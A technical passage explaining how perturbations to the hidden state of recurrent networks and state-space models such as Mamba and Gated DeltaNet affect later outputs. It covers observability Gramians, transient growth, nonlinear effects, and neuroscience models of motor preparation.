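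This limit does not hold for non-normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are not all perpendicular. A change to the state can grow for several steps before it decays, even though every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. This is called transient growth. For example, let A have rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let the output be cell 1. The eigenvalues are again 0.9 and 0.5, but each step now adds twice cell 2 to cell 1. Adding 1 to cell 2 changes the output at lag j by

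5 × (0.9^j − 0.5^j)

The changes are 0, 2, 2.8, 3.02 and 2.97. They peak at lag 3, as before, but are five times as large. The total effect is 74, which is 14 times the 5.26 from adding 1 to cell 1, even though adding to cell 1 changes the output immediately and this perturbation does not.

The factor of five comes from the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−5, 1), which lie along lines only 11 degrees apart. The small change (0, 1) equals five times (1, 0) plus (−5, 1), two large vectors that nearly cancel. They decay at different rates, so they stop cancelling, and a large remainder appears in cell 1. Cancellation and transient growth can thus be the same process described in different coordinates. The choice of coordinates doesn't change the output, but whether the perturbation counts as small depends on the units of the cells.

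The largest singular value of A shows whether a change can grow, because it is the greatest factor by which one step can lengthen the change. In this example it is 2.24, although the largest eigenvalue is 0.9. Growth in the state affects the output only if it reaches the readout. If the output were cell 2 instead, adding 1 to cell 2 would produce output changes that halve at each step, and the growth in cell 1 would have no effect on the output.

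An even simpler case is A = g u vᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the readout is uᵀ. A unit change along v has no immediate effect on the output. One step turns it into g times u, which changes the output by g, and the next step erases it. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) examines continuous-time networks with low-rank connection matrices, which can turn a chosen initial state into a chosen output state perpendicular to it. It also reports that networks with random connections amplify changes only in a narrow range of parameters close to instability, so a non-normal matrix does not guarantee a large delayed effect.

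### Memory in non-normal networks

Neuroscientists have studied transient growth as a possible basis for short-term memory. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) asked how much a noisy linear network's present state reveals about an input that arrived k steps earlier. An input perturbs the state along some direction v, and after k steps the perturbation has become A^k v. Every cell also receives fresh noise at each step, and the network carries that noise forward.

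Fisher information measures how much of the input remains after k steps by comparing the change A^k v with the accumulated noise. Its sum over all k is the network's memory capacity. With noise of variance 1, every stable normal network has a capacity of 1, whatever its size and wherever the input enters. A network of N cells can have a capacity of at most N, and only strongly non-normal networks can reach a capacity that grows in proportion to N.

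A chain of cells shows where the extra capacity comes from. Suppose the input enters at one end, and each step moves the contents to the next cell and multiplies them by g. After k steps, the squared signal is g^(2k), and the cell that holds it has accumulated noise of variance 1 + g² + ... + g^(2k). The Fisher information at delay k is the squared signal divided by this variance.

| Gain g | Information at delay k, for large k | Capacity of a 100-cell chain |
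|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | close to 0 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1/(k + 1) | 5.19 |
| 2 | close to 0.75 | 75.3 |

With a gain above 1, the signal grows along with the noise already in the chain, so noise that enters later is small by comparison. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) compares chains, with and without feedback, to networks that use an identity or random orthogonal matrix. In the chains, the signal grows for a number of steps proportional to N and then dies out, abruptly without feedback and more gradually with it. The identity and orthogonal networks are normal and cannot amplify the signal.

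Such growth soon exceeds what real cells can represent. A gain of 2 at each connection in a chain of 100 cells multiplies the signal by about 6 × 10²⁹. In *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli proposed a chain whose layers get wider instead, with k neurons in layer k and connections of strength about 1/k. This spreads the growing signal over more neurons. A simulated chain of 135 layers and about 9,000 neurons held a memory for 135 times the response time of a single neuron. But the chain's capacity grows only with the square root of the number of neurons.

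Goldman (2009), in *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, showed that a recurrent network can pass activity through a sequence of patterns, each spread over many neurons, as if it were a feedforward chain, even when the chain isn't visible in the wiring. The eigenvectors don't reveal this structure, so he used the Schur decomposition, which writes A in a basis of perpendicular patterns, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the connections between patterns on only one side of it. A matrix is normal exactly when all these connections are zero. In a network with a hidden chain, ablating a single neuron disturbs several patterns at once, while ablating a single pattern can have a purely delayed effect.

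A chain can also hold an output steady without any slow mode. If the readout sums all five cells of the shift register, a change to cell 5 alters the output by 1 at each of lags 0 to 4 and then disappears. Goldman's networks could similarly be tuned to integrate their inputs perfectly. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) simulated networks with a strictly triangular N×N matrix, whose eigenvalues are all zero. Their transients grew with connection strength and stopped at step N, because the Nth power of such a matrix is zero.

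Memory capacity and the observability Gramian measure different things. Fisher information measures what an ideal observer could detect in the present state despite the noise, without assuming a fixed readout. The Gramian uses a fixed readout and includes no noise, because a perturbation experiment compares two runs that are otherwise identical. In a chain with a gain of 1, a perturbation reaches the end at full size however long the chain is, but its Fisher information falls as 1/(k + 1) because noise accumulates.

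Non-normality also affects the two measures differently. Lee's company preprint *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (2026) shows that the capacity averaged over all input directions is always 1, so non-normality can only redistribute capacity among directions. In 32-cell networks made by strongly distorting orthogonal matrices, the best input direction had a median capacity of 7.7 and the worst 0.0008. The Gramian has no such constraint. In the two-cell example above, doubling the connection from cell 2 to cell 1 quadruples the total effect of perturbing cell 2 without reducing the total effect of perturbing cell 1.

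### Eigenvalues near 1

In a diagonal model, perturbing a single mode with eigenvalue λ and readout weight 1 changes the output by λ^j at lag j, per unit of perturbation. The squared effect summed over all lags is 1/(1 − λ²), and the first k lags, starting at lag 0, contribute a fraction 1 − λ^(2k) of that total. As λ approaches 1, both the total and the number of lags needed to capture a given fraction of it rise steeply.

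| Eigenvalue | Lag by which the effect has halved | Total effect | Horizon that captures 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.26 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 | 150 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 500 | 1,498 |

A slow mode can have a larger total effect than a fast one even if its readout weight is small. With a readout weight of 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 0.999, a unit perturbation changes the present output by only 0.1, but its total effect in the Gramian, which sums the squared output changes over time, is 5.0. A mode with a weight of 1 and an eigenvalue of 0.5 has ten times the immediate effect and about a quarter of the total. However, the slow mode's total consists of hundreds of small changes, and whether they matter more than one large change depends on what the output is used for, which can't be determined from the Gramian.

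Eigenvalues alone do not set the horizon in a non-normal model such as a long shift register, whose eigenvalues are all zero.

### Why the infinite sum fails for unstable dynamics

The infinite-horizon Gramian exists only if every mode that affects the output decays. If a mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 affects the output, its effect never fades, so each step adds the same amount to the Gramian's sum, which grows without limit. If the eigenvalue is above 1, each step adds more than the one before.

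The Lyapunov equation can have a solution even when A is unstable, but that solution is not the total effect. For a single cell with an eigenvalue of 1.1 and a readout weight of 1, the equation is q = 1 + 1.21q, which gives q = −4.76. The total effect is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It's therefore necessary to check that A is stable before using the solution. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the equation becomes q = 1 + q and has no solution.

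The finite-horizon Gramian still exists in all these cases because it has only k terms. Lee likewise restricts Fisher memory to a finite horizon so that it stays defined for networks whose eigenvalues have magnitude 1.

With unstable dynamics, though, the result may depend more on the horizon than on the perturbation. If the slower mode in the two-mode example grows by a factor of 1.1 per step instead of shrinking by a factor of 0.9, the total effect over a horizon of 20 is 208 for (1, −1) and 217 for (1, 1). The first total is 96 percent of the second, and this ratio approaches 100 percent as the horizon grows. Because the growing mode dominates both totals, comparing them over a long horizon doesn't reveal that one perturbation acts immediately and the other doesn't.

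## What changes when the recurrence is nonlinear or depends on the input?

In a linear model with fixed matrices, the effect of a perturbation depends only on the perturbation and the lag. In an LSTM, the next state is a nonlinear function of the current one, so the effect also depends on the state at the time of the perturbation. In a Mamba layer, the effect also depends on the tokens that follow the perturbation.

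### Jacobians along a run

A general recurrent model computes h_(t+1) = F(h_t, x_t) and y_t = G(h_t, x_t). If F and G are smooth, each step acts on a very small perturbation like a matrix. This matrix, the Jacobian J_t, lists the rate at which each cell of h_(t+1) changes with each cell of h_t. The Jacobian C_t does the same for the outputs. To first order, a perturbation δ at step t changes the output at lag j by

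C_(t+j) J_(t+j−1) ... J_(t+1) J_t δ

If every J equals A and every C is the same, this is C A^j δ again. In general, the observability matrix stacks the blocks C_t, C_(t+1)J_t, C_(t+2)J_(t+1)J_t and so on, and the Gramian is still O_kᵀO_k. But both apply only to one run and one starting step. The same direction may have a larger effect, or none, on a different text. The Lyapunov equation no longer helps because there is no single A to put into it.

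In practice, automatic differentiation makes it unnecessary to write out the Jacobians. Forward mode propagates one δ through the run and gives its first-order effect on the output at every lag. Reverse mode starts from a single output value and gives its sensitivity to every direction of the earlier state.

The product gives the exact effect of a perturbation of any size on the layer's own output if the recurrence is affine and the layer's inputs stay the same. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) calls a recurrence affine if its Jacobian doesn't depend on the state. The next state is then a matrix times the present state plus a vector, where the matrix and vector depend only on the inputs. Mamba and the gated delta-rule layers are affine in this sense, but tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs are not.

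### Where the first-order estimate fails

A single tanh cell can work as a switch. Suppose h_(t+1) = tanh(2h_t) and the output is h. The cell has two stable fixed points, 0.9575 and −0.9575. The Jacobian at each is 0.166, so to a first-order approximation, any perturbation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

Subtracting 0.9 from the upper resting value leaves the cell at 0.0575, from which it climbs back, but subtracting 1 leaves it at −0.0425, from which it falls to the lower resting value. At lag 3, the estimated change from this second perturbation is −0.005, while the actual change is −1.28 and eventually reaches −1.915. The slightly larger perturbation therefore changes the output permanently, and the Jacobians along the unperturbed run don't show this.

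ReLU, the function max(z, 0), has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it, so a first-order estimate of a perturbation's effect can be too small or too large. Suppose a cell passes max(h − 1, 0) to the output. When h is 0.4, the estimated effect of raising h is zero. This is correct if h rises by 0.5, but raising h by 1 increases the output by 0.4. When h is 1.2, the estimate predicts that ablating the cell (setting h to 0) will lower the output by 1.2, but the output falls by only 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.

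Gates cause the same problem when they saturate, meaning their value is so close to 0 or 1 that the curve is nearly flat. A gate whose weighted input is 8 has the value 0.9997. Setting that input to 0 lowers the gate to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the slope at 8 gives a drop of only 0.003.

Saturation can also delay an effect. An LSTM cell with contents c outputs tanh(c) when its output gate is fully open. Lowering c from 5 to 4 changes this output by 0.0006. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the next five tokens each subtract 0.9, the contents become 0.5 without the perturbation and −0.5 with it, and the outputs differ by 0.92. The Jacobian product gives a fairly good estimate of this difference, 0.79, because it uses the slope of the readout at the later step.

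### A memory that waits for a cue

Suppose a model has one cell, which keeps its value forever, and a readout that multiplies this value by 1 when the current token is a cue and by 0 otherwise. A perturbation δ made to the cell 15 steps before the cue has no effect on the output at lags 0 to 14, then changes it by δ at lag 15.

A time-invariant linear model with one output would need at least 16 cells to delay a perturbation's first effect on the output until lag 15. The n-step rule doesn't apply here because the readout changes, so the unobservable subspace can stay the same for any number of steps and then shrink.

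When a memory cell is read only after a cue token, the input text determines whether perturbing the cell affects the output. The perturbation changes no output at any lag if the cue never arrives or if another token clears the cell first. A Mamba layer can implement such a memory by storing the value in a direction orthogonal to the readout vectors of the intervening tokens.

Nonlinearity can break the rule even without inputs. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Ching and Akutsu, 2026) constructs a network of four cells that hold 0 or 1 and are updated by thresholds on weighted sums. Each step moves the values one cell to the right and returns the last value to the first cell. If the state is 1000 or 0111, the step also flips every value. The output is the value of the last cell.

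The first five outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 from the state 0101 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 from 1101. Flipping the first cell of 0101 therefore first changes the output at lag 4, one step later than is possible in any time-invariant linear model with four cells and one output. The two runs separate because the perturbed one passes through 0111, where the extra flip occurs.

### How Mamba and delta-rule layers differ

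In all of these layers, a token can change the readout. The layers differ in whether a hidden-state direction that the readout misses can also start to affect the output while the readout stays the same.

In the original Mamba, each channel has a state of several cells and a diagonal matrix with negative entries a_i. Each token sets a step size Δ, and the step multiplies cell i by exp(Δa_i). The exponents add up across tokens, so with a fixed readout, a perturbation's effect depends on the total step size rather than the number of tokens. For example, with two cells, entries −1 and −2, and a readout that adds the cells, the perturbation (1, −1) has no immediate effect. Its effect peaks at 0.25 when the step sizes add up to 0.69, which takes about 7 tokens at Δ = 0.1 and about 693 at Δ = 0.001.

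*Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (Gracyk, 2025) uses a Vandermonde matrix to derive a condition for Mamba similar to the Hautus test. The derivation uses fixed matrices A and C, so the condition applies to a layer that receives the same token repeatedly, but not to one whose readout changes from token to token.

In Mamba-2, each head's transition matrix is a scalar times the identity, so a perturbation shrinks without changing direction. If Cδ = 0 at lag 0, the perturbation can affect the layer's output only if a later token produces a different C. For example, let δ = (0, 1), let the readout C be (1, 0) at first and (0.6, 0.8) ten tokens later, and let each step keep 95 percent of the state. The effect is zero at lag 0 and 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.48 at lag 10. Over k tokens, the layer can expose at most k directions of each channel's state, and it reaches k only if the k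 readouts are linearly independent.

Mamba-3 keeps the common factor but adds rotation. According to the equations in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, by Fujii and Yamakita (2026), each token adds to a set of angles, and the layer rotates pairs of entries in its readout by the accumulated angles. Even if the same token repeats, the readout keeps rotating, so a perturbation in a direction that it missed before can later affect the output. The two-cell model that turned by 10 degrees per step used the same mechanism, except that in Mamba-3 the token sets the angle. The layer may leave some coordinates unrotated, and those behave as in Mamba-2.

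In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the update factor α(I − βkkᵀ) subtracts a multiple of the key k from a perturbation δ, which can make the perturbation visible to a readout vector q that was orthogonal to it. For example, if q = (1, 0), δ = (0, 1), k = (0.6, 0.8) and α = β = 1, the update subtracts 0.8k from δ and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), so the perturbation's effect on the readout changes from 0 to −0.48. A single update can have this effect only if k has a nonzero dot product with both q and δ. In Kimi Delta Attention, the rows of the state decay at different rates, which can also make a hidden perturbation affect the readout.

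| Layer | What one step does to a perturbation | Can it appear if the token's own readout stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | shrinks each cell at its own rate | yes, as a cancellation ends |
| Mamba-2 | shrinks all cells equally | no |
| Mamba-3 | shrinks all cells equally while the readout rotates | yes, through rotation |
| Gated DeltaNet | shrinks all cells equally and removes part of the component along k | yes, if the keys overlap suitably |
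| Kimi Delta Attention | as Gated DeltaNet, with a decay rate for each row | yes, in either way |

The order of the tokens matters for only some of these layers. Diagonal matrices commute, so for the layers in the first two rows of the table, swapping two tokens that come after the perturbation and before the scored output doesn't change the effect, provided each token's coefficients stay the same. Two delta-rule updates generally don't commute. Fujii and Yamakita show that they commute only if the keys are parallel or perpendicular, or if one update removes nothing.

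They added such an update to Mamba-3 and trained it to track swaps among five objects. At the training length of 64 swaps, a single block of ordinary Mamba-3 had a final accuracy of 0.78 percent, which is chance level, while the extended version reached 100 percent. Because this mixing lets a layer track order, it can also make the effect of an ablation depend on order.

### Delays through higher layers and sampled tokens

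So far the perturbation has waited inside the state that the researcher changed. It can also leave that state early and wait elsewhere.

In a stack of recurrent layers, a perturbation may immediately change its own layer's output without changing the model's prediction much. The layers above write the changed output into their own states. Suppose a lower cell keeps half of its contents at each step, and an upper cell adds the lower cell's output to 99 percent of its own contents. If we add 1 to the lower cell, only about a millionth of that change remains there after 20 steps, but the upper cell still differs by 1.65. If the model reads the upper cell only when a cue arrives at lag 20, the prediction changes then, long after the lower cell has almost returned to its unperturbed value.

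A Gramian that covers only the lower layer misses this. It places 98 percent of the lower cell's total effect in the first three outputs, which is correct only for that layer's output, not the model's. Treating the states of all layers as one long state and multiplying the Jacobians of the whole stack fixes this. This larger model is no longer affine, because upper Mamba layers compute their step sizes and readouts from the changed output of the lower one. In a hybrid model, the attention cache can also store the change.

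In a model that generates text, a perturbation can also affect later outputs through the sampled tokens, because each one becomes the next input. Suppose it raises the probability of one of two possible tokens from 0.50 to 0.51. If the perturbed and unperturbed runs use the same random numbers, they choose different tokens 1 percent of the time. If a shift of that size persisted for 100 steps, the runs would have a 63 percent chance of choosing different tokens at least once. After the first different token, the inputs no longer cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, and the runs can keep diverging after the original change to the state has disappeared.

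When the model always picks the most probable token, a shift smaller than the top token's lead over the runner-up has no effect through the choice of token, but a slightly larger one makes the model pick a different token.

Feeding a model's generated tokens back as input cannot make a perturbation affect the output earlier than feeding it the unperturbed run's tokens would. The perturbed and unperturbed runs receive the same inputs until their outputs differ. If the perturbation changes no output probability on the unperturbed run's text, the model will generate that same text. A later section discusses whether an experiment should allow this feedback, which is a choice about scoring.

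### Which nonlinear networks are observable?

For nonlinear networks, a rank test at one state can at best settle what happens nearby. Observability for the whole network means that for any two different states, some input sequence makes the outputs differ. The mathematicians Albertini and Sontag found a condition for this in 1994, which Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) restate in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*. It concerns networks of the form

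h_(t+1) = σ(R h_t + W x_t), y_t = C h_t

Shifted and stretched copies of the function σ must be linearly independent, apart from trivial repetitions, as they are for tanh and the logistic function. Every cell must also receive some input, and no two cells may have input weights that are equal or exactly opposite.

Under these assumptions, two things can still make the network unobservable. The first is a group of cells that the readout ignores and that feed no cells outside the group. The second is a nonzero perturbation with both Cδ = 0 and Rδ = 0, which does not affect the current output and disappears after one step. Either can occur without the other, so Hasani and colleagues are wrong to treat them as equivalent. If R is the identity and C is (1, 0), the second cell never affects the output, but no nonzero perturbation disappears. If every entry of R and C is 1, the readout weights both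 cells, but the perturbation (1, −1) satisfies both equations.

The nonlinear condition is much easier to satisfy than the linear one. For example, consider a model with two cells that each keep 90 percent of their contents at each step and a readout that adds them. If the model is linear, the cells share an eigenvalue, so the perturbation (1, −1) never affects the output. The same model meets the nonlinear condition if it applies tanh at each step and the input enters the cells with weights 1 and 2.

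If the network starts from zero and (0.5, −0.5) is added to its state, the two cells remain exact opposites as long as the input stays at zero, and the output never changes. If the next input is 1 instead, it pushes the cells onto different parts of the tanh curve, and the output at lag 1 changes by 0.084. The theorem guarantees only that some input will reveal the perturbation, so a network can be observable even though a given test text shows no effect at any lag. The theorem also sets no limit on the lag and no minimum size for the effect.

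Hasani and colleagues considered the interacting gates of an LSTM too complex for such an analysis and measured the responses of single cells instead. Defourneau and Petreczky (2019), in *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, took an algebraic approach to simpler networks in continuous time. Because the derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², a polynomial in tanh itself, they can add variables for the tanh terms and rewrite a network as a system of polynomial equations, which can be studied with computer algebra tools. The new system is much larger than the network, with 704 variables for 64 tanh cells and ten possible input values.

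The minimum number of cells an observer must read depends on the kind of cell. Sun and colleagues prove that one cell is enough for certain threshold networks with 0-or-1 states. Their construction has h blocks of K cells, where K is at least 4, h is odd, and K and h share no factor greater than 1. The observer needs (K + 1)h successive outputs, so a network of 12 cells in three blocks of four takes 15 outputs. Distinguishing 2¹² states requires at least 12 binary outputs, so 15 is close to the minimum.

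ReLU networks whose states can be any real numbers need far more outputs, which must include at least half of the cells. To prove this, Sun and colleagues hold the observed cells fixed and consider two cases, one with the other cells pushed very far in some direction and one with them pushed equally far in the opposite direction. A next-step cell that depends on the unobserved cells will be active in one case and at zero in the other, so in at least one of the two cases no more than half of the cells are active.

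If the unobserved cells outnumber the active ones, some small change to the unobserved cells leaves every active cell's input the same and every inactive cell at zero. This change affects neither the present output nor the next state, so it can't affect later outputs either.

Observing half the cells can be enough to determine the whole state. In one four-cell example, the network computes the positive parts of x_1 + x_2, −x_1 − x_2, x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1, and the observer reads the last two cells. Subtracting the fourth cell from the third gives x_1 − x_2 at lag 1 and x_1 + x_2 at lag 2, so three successive outputs are enough. A ten-cell example with five observed cells uses seven successive outputs. The bound for a linear network with the same numbers of cells would be six, though the paper does not show that six would fail here.

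The proof relies on extreme states that real runs could avoid, some of which may contain negative numbers that a ReLU network never produces by itself. To test for the problem in a bounded range, Sun and colleagues generated 100 random networks with 10, 12 or 14 cells and starting values between −50 and 50. For every set they tried with fewer than half of the cells, they found two states whose outputs stayed within 0.01 of each other up to step 40. If all weights, biases and starting values are nonnegative, ReLU never switches a cell off, and Kalman's rank test applies unchanged.

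### How ReLU makes perturbations fade

ReLU can also weaken perturbations that do not disappear at once. Foucault, Mamalet and Malgouyres (2025) compare two versions of an orthogonal network in *HadamRNN*. An orthogonal matrix W preserves the length of every vector. In the linear version, a change z to an input enters the state as Uz and becomes W^j Uz after j steps, with its length unchanged. In the other version, ReLU follows each step, and the Jacobian product has the form

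D_T W ... D_(t+1) W D_t U

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active cell and a 0 for each inactive one, so multiplying by D never lengthens a vector. If half of the cells were inactive and the perturbation were spread evenly over all the cells, each step would remove half of its squared length, and about a thousandth of it would remain after ten steps. Large perturbations can't grow in this network either, because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

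Foucault and colleagues tested how well a perturbation persists with and without ReLU, using a network of 128 cells and an input sequence of 200 steps. They added 1 to one coordinate of a single input, compared the final hidden states, and repeated the test for every position in the sequence. Without ReLU, the difference was the same size at every position, but with ReLU it was smaller for earlier changes. The result also applies to hidden-state perturbations, because changing an input adds a vector to the state. They did not measure outputs, so the test does not show how much of the surviving difference a readout would detect.

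Trained networks showed a matching difference in memory. The linear version learned to copy symbols across 1,000 steps, but the ReLU version failed. On handwritten digits presented pixel by pixel, the linear version reached 96.6 percent accuracy and the ReLU version reached 65.1 percent.

### Why affine recurrences cannot correct stored errors

A hidden-state perturbation should fade if it is an error but persist if it is a memory. Chung and colleagues argue that an affine recurrence must apply the same dynamics to both.

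Consider a model that tracks the order of three objects as tokens swap them around. For each order g it has a reference state c_g. Some token sequences, such as the same swap twice, restore whatever order the objects were in. After such a sequence, an exact tracker must be back at the c_g from which it started. If the model is affine, the whole sequence acts on the state as h → Ah + b. Applying this to two reference states and subtracting gives

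A(c_g − c_g′) = c_g − c_g′

So A leaves unchanged every difference between reference states, and every combination of those differences. These directions store the order. A perturbation along them is back at full size after every such sequence, however many times the sequence repeats. Any shrinking along these directions would also bring the reference states closer together.

A state-dependent network can avoid this. The tanh switch preserves both of its resting values exactly and shrinks small errors around each to a sixth of their size at every step. Large perturbations, however, move the cell to the other resting value, where it stays.

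An approximate affine model makes a small error at each step, and errors along the storing directions accumulate. Chung and colleagues estimate that if these errors drift steadily, the states become unreadable when the accumulated drift reaches about half the smallest distance between them, as measured in the readout. With a smallest distance of 1 and a drift of 0.005 per step, that would take 100 steps.

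To test the argument, they trained small models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and recorded the longest tested sequence on which accuracy stayed at or above 90 percent. The table shows each model's result on the three-object task with its best configuration and random seed. The token-gated network is a dense recurrent network whose gates depend only on the current token. Gated DeltaProduct applies several delta-rule updates per token.

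| Model | Recurrence | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | did not learn | did not learn |
| Mamba-3 | affine | did not learn | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | affine | did not learn | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 400 | 200 |
| Token-gated network | affine | 500 | 1,000 |
| tanh network | state-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Another experiment added random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and ran the noisy and original copies on the same tokens. In the tanh network, the difference between the copies fell by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. In the token-gated network, it grew. It shrank in Mamba and Mamba-3, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem assumes exact tracking, and these models don't meet that assumption because they shrink everything in the state, including the differences that store the order.

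The theorem doesn't imply that an affine model must fail soon. The token-gated network reached the longest tested length without correcting its errors, because the distances between its stored states grew along with the errors. Across the affine models on this task, tracking tended to fail at longer lengths when the spread of states took more steps to reach half the smallest distance between stored states (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales). The failures came after that point, when the spread was about equal to the full distance. This supports accumulated error as the cause of failure, but the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks.

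The theorem covers a single affine map, but a stack of layers is nonlinear as a whole. Even so, adding layers can't by itself remove an error from the lowest layer's state. With fixed inputs, that layer receives nothing from the layers above, so they can only compensate for the error in their own states.

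## What have experiments on recurrent networks found?

Neurons in a monkey's motor cortex become active before the arm moves, and their activity depends on which movement will follow. Neuroscientists have modeled this with recurrent networks whose state produces no movement at first but determines the movement that comes next. Machine-learning researchers have run related tests on GRUs that store a sequence and repeat it later.

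### Starting states with no immediate output

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) simulated a motor cortex of 200 neurons that drives a two-jointed arm. The hidden state has one number per neuron. ReLU turns these numbers into firing rates, and the readout C computes the torques at the two joints from these rates. The model runs in continuous time, so delays are measured in milliseconds instead of steps.

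The model makes eight straight reaches, each from its own starting state. Kao and colleagues optimized the eight states and the readout together until the torques moved the hand along the desired paths. They also required all eight states to lie in the null space of the readout, so none produces torque when the movement begins. Torques appear only as the network's connections change the state.

The network also receives the same input during all eight reaches, so only the starting state determines where the hand goes. Other networks in the study made the reaches without this input.

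The null-space constraint covers the eight starting states but not the states the network passes through to reach them. Those intermediate states produced small torques that would have made the arm drift before the reach, so Kao and colleagues set the torques to zero during preparation. In a variant of the model, they penalized early torques instead, and the network still prepared quickly.

### Prospective against immediate potency

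The immediate potency of a direction is the effect of a fixed-size perturbation along it on the present torques. Its prospective potency is the perturbation's total effect on the torques of the movement that follows. For a perturbation δ of length 1, this is δᵀQδ, where Q is now the continuous-time observability Gramian. Each starting state has no immediate potency but high prospective potency, because it generates the reach.

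Kao and colleagues perturbed the starting states by the same amount in different directions and found three kinds of outcome.

| Direction | Later activity of the neurons | Later torques |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectively potent | changes | change |
| Prospectively readout-null | changes | stay almost the same |
| Prospectively dynamic-null | stays almost the same | stay almost the same |

In the linear model of two cells that each keep 90 percent of their contents at each step, the perturbation (1, −1) is readout-null because it lasts for many steps but always cancels in the output. A direction is dynamic-null if it corresponds to a cell that loses nearly all of its contents at each step and barely affects the readout or the other cells.

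Both kinds of null direction have small values of δᵀQδ, so Q alone is not enough to distinguish them. Replacing C with the identity matrix gives a second Gramian that adds up changes in the neurons themselves. Under this Gramian, readout-null directions have large values and dynamic-null directions still have small ones. A researcher who finds no later change in the output can compare the two values to check whether the perturbation died out or persisted where the readout does not detect it.

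### Why about eight directions matter when there are two outputs

C produces only two torques, so they can depend on at most two independent directions of the state at any one moment, but Kao and colleagues found that about eight directions matter for the movement as a whole. The network keeps transforming the state, so torques at different times depend on different combinations of the starting activity.

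Kao and colleagues estimate dimensionality with the participation ratio, so their figure of eight is an effective number of dimensions rather than the rank of Q. The ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. The five-cell shift register, whose Gramian is the identity matrix, has a ratio of 5. For the two-mode model with decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the Gramian has rank 2, but its eigenvalues of 5.98 and 0.62 give a ratio of only 1.2.

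The remaining directions in the 200-neuron model can therefore have a much weaker effect. Q depends on the connections and the readout, not on the starting states, so the measure does not itself guarantee the match between eight directions and eight reaches. But the optimization that produced the readout used those eight reaches.

The effective number also depends on the coordinates, because changing them, like changing units, generally changes the eigenvalues of Q. Kao and colleagues transformed the coordinates of the connections, the readout and the starting states together. In the linear approximation, the transformed network produces exactly the same torques as the original. However, its matrix is normal, so its activity can only shrink during the movement, whereas activity in the original network grows at first.

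### Large deviations that do not disturb the movement

If only a few directions matter, a network should be able to start from many states and still make the right movement. Kao and colleagues tested this with a controller that steers the network toward a suitable starting state. The controller minimizes both the expected torque errors during the upcoming movement and the size of its own inputs, so it makes little correction along directions that hardly affect the movement. After 50 milliseconds of preparation, the network could make accurate reaches, although most neurons were still far from their eventual firing rates.

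They then simulated using light to disrupt the cortex during preparation. A strong input excited a random 60 percent of the inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds, which suppressed most of the network. The state deviated by similar amounts in three groups of directions. The first, the coding subspace, distinguishes the eight reaches from one another. The second, the persistent subspace, contains most of the deviation still present at the end of preparation. The third contains most of the rest.

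After the disruption, the deviation in the coding subspace disappeared quickly, while the deviation in the persistent subspace grew for a while. The reaches were still accurate. Directions in the persistent subspace were on average 729 times less potent than those in the coding subspace.

As a control, Kao and colleagues shuffled the leftover deviation among the neurons just before the movement. This kept its size the same but spread it over both potent and null directions. The reaches became visibly distorted, which shows that the original deviation was harmless because of its direction, not its size.

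The controller, which was active during preparation, produced the selective recovery, so the recovery is not evidence that the network's own dynamics correct such errors. Kao and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a 2016 experiment in which Li and colleagues disrupted the premotor cortex of mice that were waiting to lick in one of two directions.

### Where the Gramian stops being a guide

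The Gramian in this study describes a linear approximation of the network, but Kao and colleagues simulated the network with nonlinear firing rates and found that δᵀQδ still predicted the torque errors well. The approximation works because few neurons fall silent in this model. A network in which many neurons switch on and off during the movement could behave differently.

Kao and colleagues also trained networks with strong random connections, whose activity is chaotic. The integral that defines Q grows without limit in these networks, so they replaced Q with the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally important. They note that this probably overestimates how many directions matter. The controller still made fast and accurate reaches possible, but this result doesn't show how many directions are potent in chaotic networks.

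Another assumption is that the starting state affects the movement. Kao and colleagues discuss experiments on mice which indicate that the motor cortex needs continuing input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to keep a movement going. If such inputs determined the whole movement, perturbing the starting state in any direction would have no lasting effect on the output.

### When a network benefits from its null space

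A network with potent directions in its null space doesn't have to use them. In *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024) showed that the same network can make the same reaches with inputs that arrive only before the movement and set up a starting state, or with inputs that arrive only during the movement, without any preparation.

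To find out which way is better, Schimel and colleagues left the network's connections fixed and optimized its inputs. The optimization penalized distance from the target, movement before the go signal, and large inputs. They then computed a preparation index, the total squared input before the go signal divided by the total after it. For a 200-neuron network like the one in the earlier study, the index rose to about 1.3 once the delay before the go signal exceeded 300 milliseconds. Preparation made the reaches faster and the inputs smaller.

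Even with longer delays, the best inputs began only a few hundred milliseconds before the movement, because the effects of earlier inputs fade too soon. When Schimel and colleagues gave the neurons a longer time constant, the best inputs began earlier.

### A source and a sink

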